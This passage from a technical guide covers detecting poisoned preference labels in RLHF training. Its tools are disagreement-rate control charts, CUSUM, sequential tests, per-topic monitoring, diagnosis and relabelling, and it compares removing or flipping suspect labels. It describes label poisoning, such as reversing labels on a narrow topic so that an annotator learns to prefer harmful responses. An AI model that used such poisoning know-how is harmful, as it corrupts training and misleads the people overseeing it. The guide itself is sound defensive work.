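A baseline taken from already poisoned labels would make the poisoning look normal, so the team should have careful raters recheck a sample of labels from the trusted period. The team also needs a new baseline whenever it changes the dataset, the labelling instructions, the annotator's training method or the source of the responses. Afzali and colleagues concluded from their online experiments that a scoring model must keep up with the strong model's changing responses, and the same applies to the baseline.

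Factories chart the share of defective goods in much the same way. NCSS's *P Charts* describes estimating the usual share and calculating limits from an initial series of samples. The default limits in *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)* are three standard errors above and below the usual share. They give a false alarm about once in 370 checks, compared with once in 20 for a test at the 5 percent level.

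D also varies between annotators trained on the same labels, so limits based only on sampling error would be too narrow. Suppose the baseline is 37 percent and D varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one point. An audit sample of 2,000 pairs adds a sampling error of 1.1 points, for a combined standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Limits three standard deviations from the baseline are then about 32.6 and 41.4 percent. If D rises to 42 percent, a single check has only a 65 percent chance of detecting the change.

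Training five annotators from different seeds and averaging their rates would narrow the limits to 33.5 and 40.5 percent and raise that chance to about 90 percent. Afzali and colleagues reported 41 minutes per annotator, so all five would take less than three and a half hours, and they would need no extra human labels.

### Gradual changes

Limits at three standard errors work well for sudden, large changes but are slow to reveal small, lasting ones. Cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts are designed for these. After each batch of audit labels, the team adds the excess over the baseline to a running total, minus an allowance k for ordinary variation, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative:

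$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + D_t - D_0 - k)$$

Here D₀ is the baseline disagreement rate and D_t is the rate in batch t. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best allowance, k, is half the change the team wants to detect. Suppose the baseline is 37 percent and the team labels 580 new pairs each week, so that each weekly rate has a standard error of two points. To detect a two-point rise, the team sets k to one point. An alarm limit of 9.5 points then gives about one false alarm in 370 weeks, if the team also keeps a matching total to detect falls in the rate.

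| Week | D that week | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 0 |
| 2 | 39% | 1 |
| 3 | 38% | 1 |
| 4 | 40% | 3 |
| 5 | 37% | 2 |
| 6 | 41% | 5 |
| 7 | 40% | 7 |
| 8 | 39% | 8 |
| 9 | 41% | 11 (alarm) |

No single week comes near the ordinary chart's limit of 43 percent. On average, a CUSUM chart set up this way detects a lasting two-point rise after about ten weeks, while the ordinary chart takes about 44.

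The chart also accumulates random differences between training runs. If a retrained annotator happens to disagree with people two points more than its predecessor did, the total grows by one point a week even though the labels are sound. The team should compare each new annotator with the old one on the same pairs, and restart the chart with a new baseline only if it finds no sign of a fault.

Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new label produces too many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated this for an AI judge, testing its disagreement with people at the 5 percent level after each new observation. The test gave a false alarm in 75 percent of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

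The paper recommends tests that stay valid however often someone checks them. A simple one for D starts with a score of 1. Each mismatch multiplies the score by 0.42/0.37 (about 1.14), and each match multiplies it by 0.58/0.63 (about 0.92). If D is still 37 percent or lower, the score has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. If D is really 42 percent, a score starting at 1 takes about 570 pairs on average to reach 20. The 5 percent limit depends on a reliable baseline. If the usual rate is actually 40 percent, the score tends to grow and will eventually reach 20 even if nothing is wrong.

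### Topics

Splitting D by topic makes a fault concentrated in one topic much easier to detect. In the earlier example, where the labels are reversed on a topic that makes up 1 percent of prompts, the overall rate rises by 0.3 points, and detecting that rise would take about 400,000 pairs in each sample. Within the topic, the rate rises from 35 to 65 percent, which 40 pairs in each sample are enough to detect.

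A random sample of 2,000 pairs would contain only about 20 from such a topic. The team therefore has to sample rare but risky topics more heavily and give those pairs less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

Watching more topics also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent topics and a 5 percent test on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Holm's correction, a standard remedy, compares the smallest of the 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent. If a team can tolerate some false alarms, it can use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false.

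Either correction must cover every comparison the team makes, including those it doesn't report. When Chandrahas applied Holm's correction to all 36 comparisons among nine language models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant.

Dividing the 5 percent false-alarm rate equally among 20 topics makes each test stricter, so detecting a rise from 37 to 47 percent on one topic takes about 720 pairs per sample instead of 380. Covering all 20 topics would take about 14,400 pairs per sample, so a team with a small budget has to choose the topics an attacker is most likely to target.

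### Confident disagreements

A confident disagreement is a mismatch where the annotator strongly preferred its own choice. In the ten-pair example, one of the four mismatches, pair 7, had a confidence above 0.5, so the rate of confident disagreement was 10 percent.

The rate of confident disagreements should be less affected by close calls, and it should be easier to monitor because it starts lower. If confident disagreements make up 5 percent of all audited pairs and a fault raises them to 7 percent, the team needs about 2,200 pairs in each sample to detect the rise. Detecting a two-point rise in D from 37 percent takes 9,200 pairs in each sample.

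The label poisoning in Afzali and colleagues' experiment might have shown up here. They reversed the labels on pairs where a reward model gave the two responses very different scores, so the annotator may have learned to prefer harmful responses confidently, but they did not report its confidence. Wu found that random mistakes in training labels mostly lower an annotator's confidence, so a team should also watch the average confidence and D itself.

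A fixed confidence cut-off is hard to reuse across datasets. Afzali and colleagues trained OPT-125M annotators on five datasets and found broadly similar distributions of confidence on four, but a noticeably different one on UltraFeedback. A team using the alarm could instead count mismatches among the 20% of pairs on which the annotator is most confident. It would then have to track average confidence separately, because that group stays the same size even if confidence falls overall.

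### What follows an alarm

The team should decide how it will respond before it sees any results. For example, it might repeat the check on newly labelled pairs if the rate barely crosses the threshold, but pause immediately if the rate rises sharply on a safety topic. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends that a crossing trigger a review proportionate to the risk, and warns that switching off a judge may remove a safeguard. Pausing is safer here because the strong model has not been trained yet.

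The diagnostic step that takes the least work is to run the current annotator and the last trusted one on both audit samples. This gives four disagreement rates, and these invented values show how to read them.

| Likely source of the rise | Old annotator, old sample | New annotator, old sample | Old annotator, new sample | New annotator, new sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new annotator | 37% | 43% | 37% | 43% |
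| New prompts, responses or audit labels | 37% | 37% | 43% | 43% |
| The new annotator, on pairs the old sample lacks | 37% | 37% | 37% | 43% |

*Who Drifted* proposes a similar comparison, in which the current judge rescores a fixed set of human-labelled items at regular intervals. Since the items and labels never change, any change in agreement must come from the judge.

### Relabelling without seeing the earlier choices

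If a team suspects the audit labels are wrong, careful raters can judge some of the pairs again without seeing either earlier choice. They should get both disputed and undisputed pairs in random order, so that they can't guess which are disputed. The undisputed pairs also serve as a control. In *TRACE* (2026), three raters checked 46 normal records mixed with records into which the researchers had introduced faults, and correctly judged all 46 to be free of faults.

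Undisputed pairs are also the only ones that can reveal shared errors. Suppose the raters side with the annotator on a share q of the disputed pairs and reject the common choice on a share x of the undisputed ones. If the raters are right, the rate of shared errors is b = (1 − D)x, and the two error rates are

$$e_w = (1-q)D + b, \qquad e_h = qD + b$$

With D at 43 percent, q at 30 percent and x at 8 percent, the annotator and the audit labels are both wrong on 4.6 percent of all pairs. In total, the annotator is wrong on about 35 percent and the audit labels on about 17 percent. Relabelling 200 pairs of each kind gives both totals a standard error of about two points. Unlike the three-rater solution, this calculation does not assume that the annotator and the labellers err independently, but it depends on the new raters being accurate.

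These figures do not show which error rate has risen. To find out, the team also needs relabelled pairs from the trusted period.

This step needs more than one rater per pair. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how people scored similar prompts in existing datasets. In one dataset, the median annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of the comparisons, and in another, the median annotator did so on about a third. Some of this inconsistency may reflect real differences between the prompts.

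*AudioProcessBench* (2026) has two people label each disputed item independently and brings in a third if they disagree. It discards items on which all three give different answers. For preference pairs, raters should be able to answer "too close to call", so they don't have to invent a preference.

### Retraining on trusted labels

If the annotator seems to be at fault, the team can train another on trusted labels and compare both annotators on the same audit sample. If D returns to its baseline with the new annotator, the first annotator's training labels are the likely cause. If D stays high, the problem may be in the training code or the audit sample.

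The comparison is fair only if both labelled sets have the same size and mix of topics. Training on fewer labels can itself raise D, so a small trusted set could hide an improvement. The team should also use several seeds for each labelled set.

The team can then leave out one source of labels at a time, such as a labelling company or a week of work, and see which omission makes D fall. With 20 sources and five seeds each, this would take 100 training runs, or about 68 hours at 41 minutes per run. This may not isolate the cause if several sources share the fault, because leaving out any one of them would have little effect.

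### Remove, flip or relabel?

The best evidence suggests that removing suspect labels works better than flipping them. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) built PrefCleanBench, a benchmark that compares 13 ways to clean preference data. In the main experiment, they cleaned each dataset, trained Llama3-8B on it with imitation and DPO, and scored the results with a separate reward model.

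One method uses a committee of six public reward models and flags a pair when most or all of them score the rejected response higher. Another trains eight models on the dataset itself and flags the pairs where they least favour the response labelled as better. The table gives the average reward after cleaning.

| Pairs flagged by | Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
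|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | – | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Most of the committee | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of the committee | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| The whole committee | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| The whole committee | Flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Models trained on the dataset | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Models trained on the dataset | Flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |

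Removing the pairs that most of the committee disputed worked best on all four datasets. Yeh and Li also tested removal with seven training methods besides DPO, and it raised the average reward in 30 of the 32 combinations of method and dataset. Flipping the labels on those pairs instead helped on Anthropic-HH but halved the reward on PKU-SafeRLHF.

Some of the results are hard to explain by label quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that the whole committee disputes halved the reward, but removing all the pairs that most of it disputes, which include the first group, raised the reward by a third. Flipping the labels that most of the committee disputes cut the reward from 6.32 to 3.18, yet GPT-4o judged that the resulting model won or tied 55 percent of its comparisons with the uncleaned model. The drop in reward is therefore weaker evidence against flipping than it looks.

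Flipping flagged labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong, while removing a correct label only loses some data. Flipping also can't fix a pair with a poor prompt. Yeh and Li examined 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them.

The committee consisted of outside models, whereas a weak annotator is trained on the labels it checks. The eight models trained on each dataset are more like a weak annotator, and removing the pairs they flagged barely improved the reward on three datasets and lowered it on the fourth. The result could be worse after an attack, because an annotator trained on poisoned labels reproduces them. Removing the pairs where its labels differ from the dataset's would then discard the sound labels and keep the poisoned ones.

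It is also unclear how many pairs to remove. Yeh and Li recommend removing 20 to 30 percent, but on UltraFeedback, removing any share from 10 to 40 percent of the pairs that the eight models flagged lowered the reward. They note that they cannot measure how many bad labels each method finds, because nobody knows which labels are wrong.

Another option is to keep disputed pairs but reduce their influence on training. In *SP²DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set DPO's β separately for each pair, using three language models' judgements of how large and how certain the difference between the responses is. They recommend reporting disagreement among these annotators as a sign of uncertainty and suggest reducing β where disagreement is high, but they did not test that reduction in their main experiments. Their recommendation supports recording disagreement, but it is not evidence for D as an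 alarm because it concerns disagreement among language models rather than with human labels.

Relabelling costs more than removal but can recover pairs that removal would waste. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a large-scale example. In the first of its two stages, people verified a set of labels, and language models labelled further pairs using similar human-verified examples as a guide. The team then trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human ones, and searched for new pairs resembling those the model got wrong, repeating this cycle eight times. Once relabelling has exposed a few bad labels, a team investigating an alarm could use the same kind of search to find more.

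The second stage used no new human labels. The team kept pairs whose original label agreed with a model trained only on human-verified data and with at least one other automatic check. Adding pairs from the 14 million it had discarded, with their labels flipped, raised the best reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The checks that identified these labels drew on human verification, which may be why flipping worked better here than in PrefCleanBench. The project also measured the accuracy of reward models, while Yeh and Li measured the quality of language models trained on the labels.

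Human effort made the largest difference in the project's tests of the first stage. Filtering new pairs with people raised the average score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for language models alone. In a separate test of how people should label, the score rose by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 when they also had AI-written notes on the task and what to look for, and 3.2 under a full protocol with search engines and AI assistants. When relabelling after an alarm, a team could let raters use search engines and run code, but should withhold any AI's opinion of which response is better, because the new labels could otherwise share that AI's errors.
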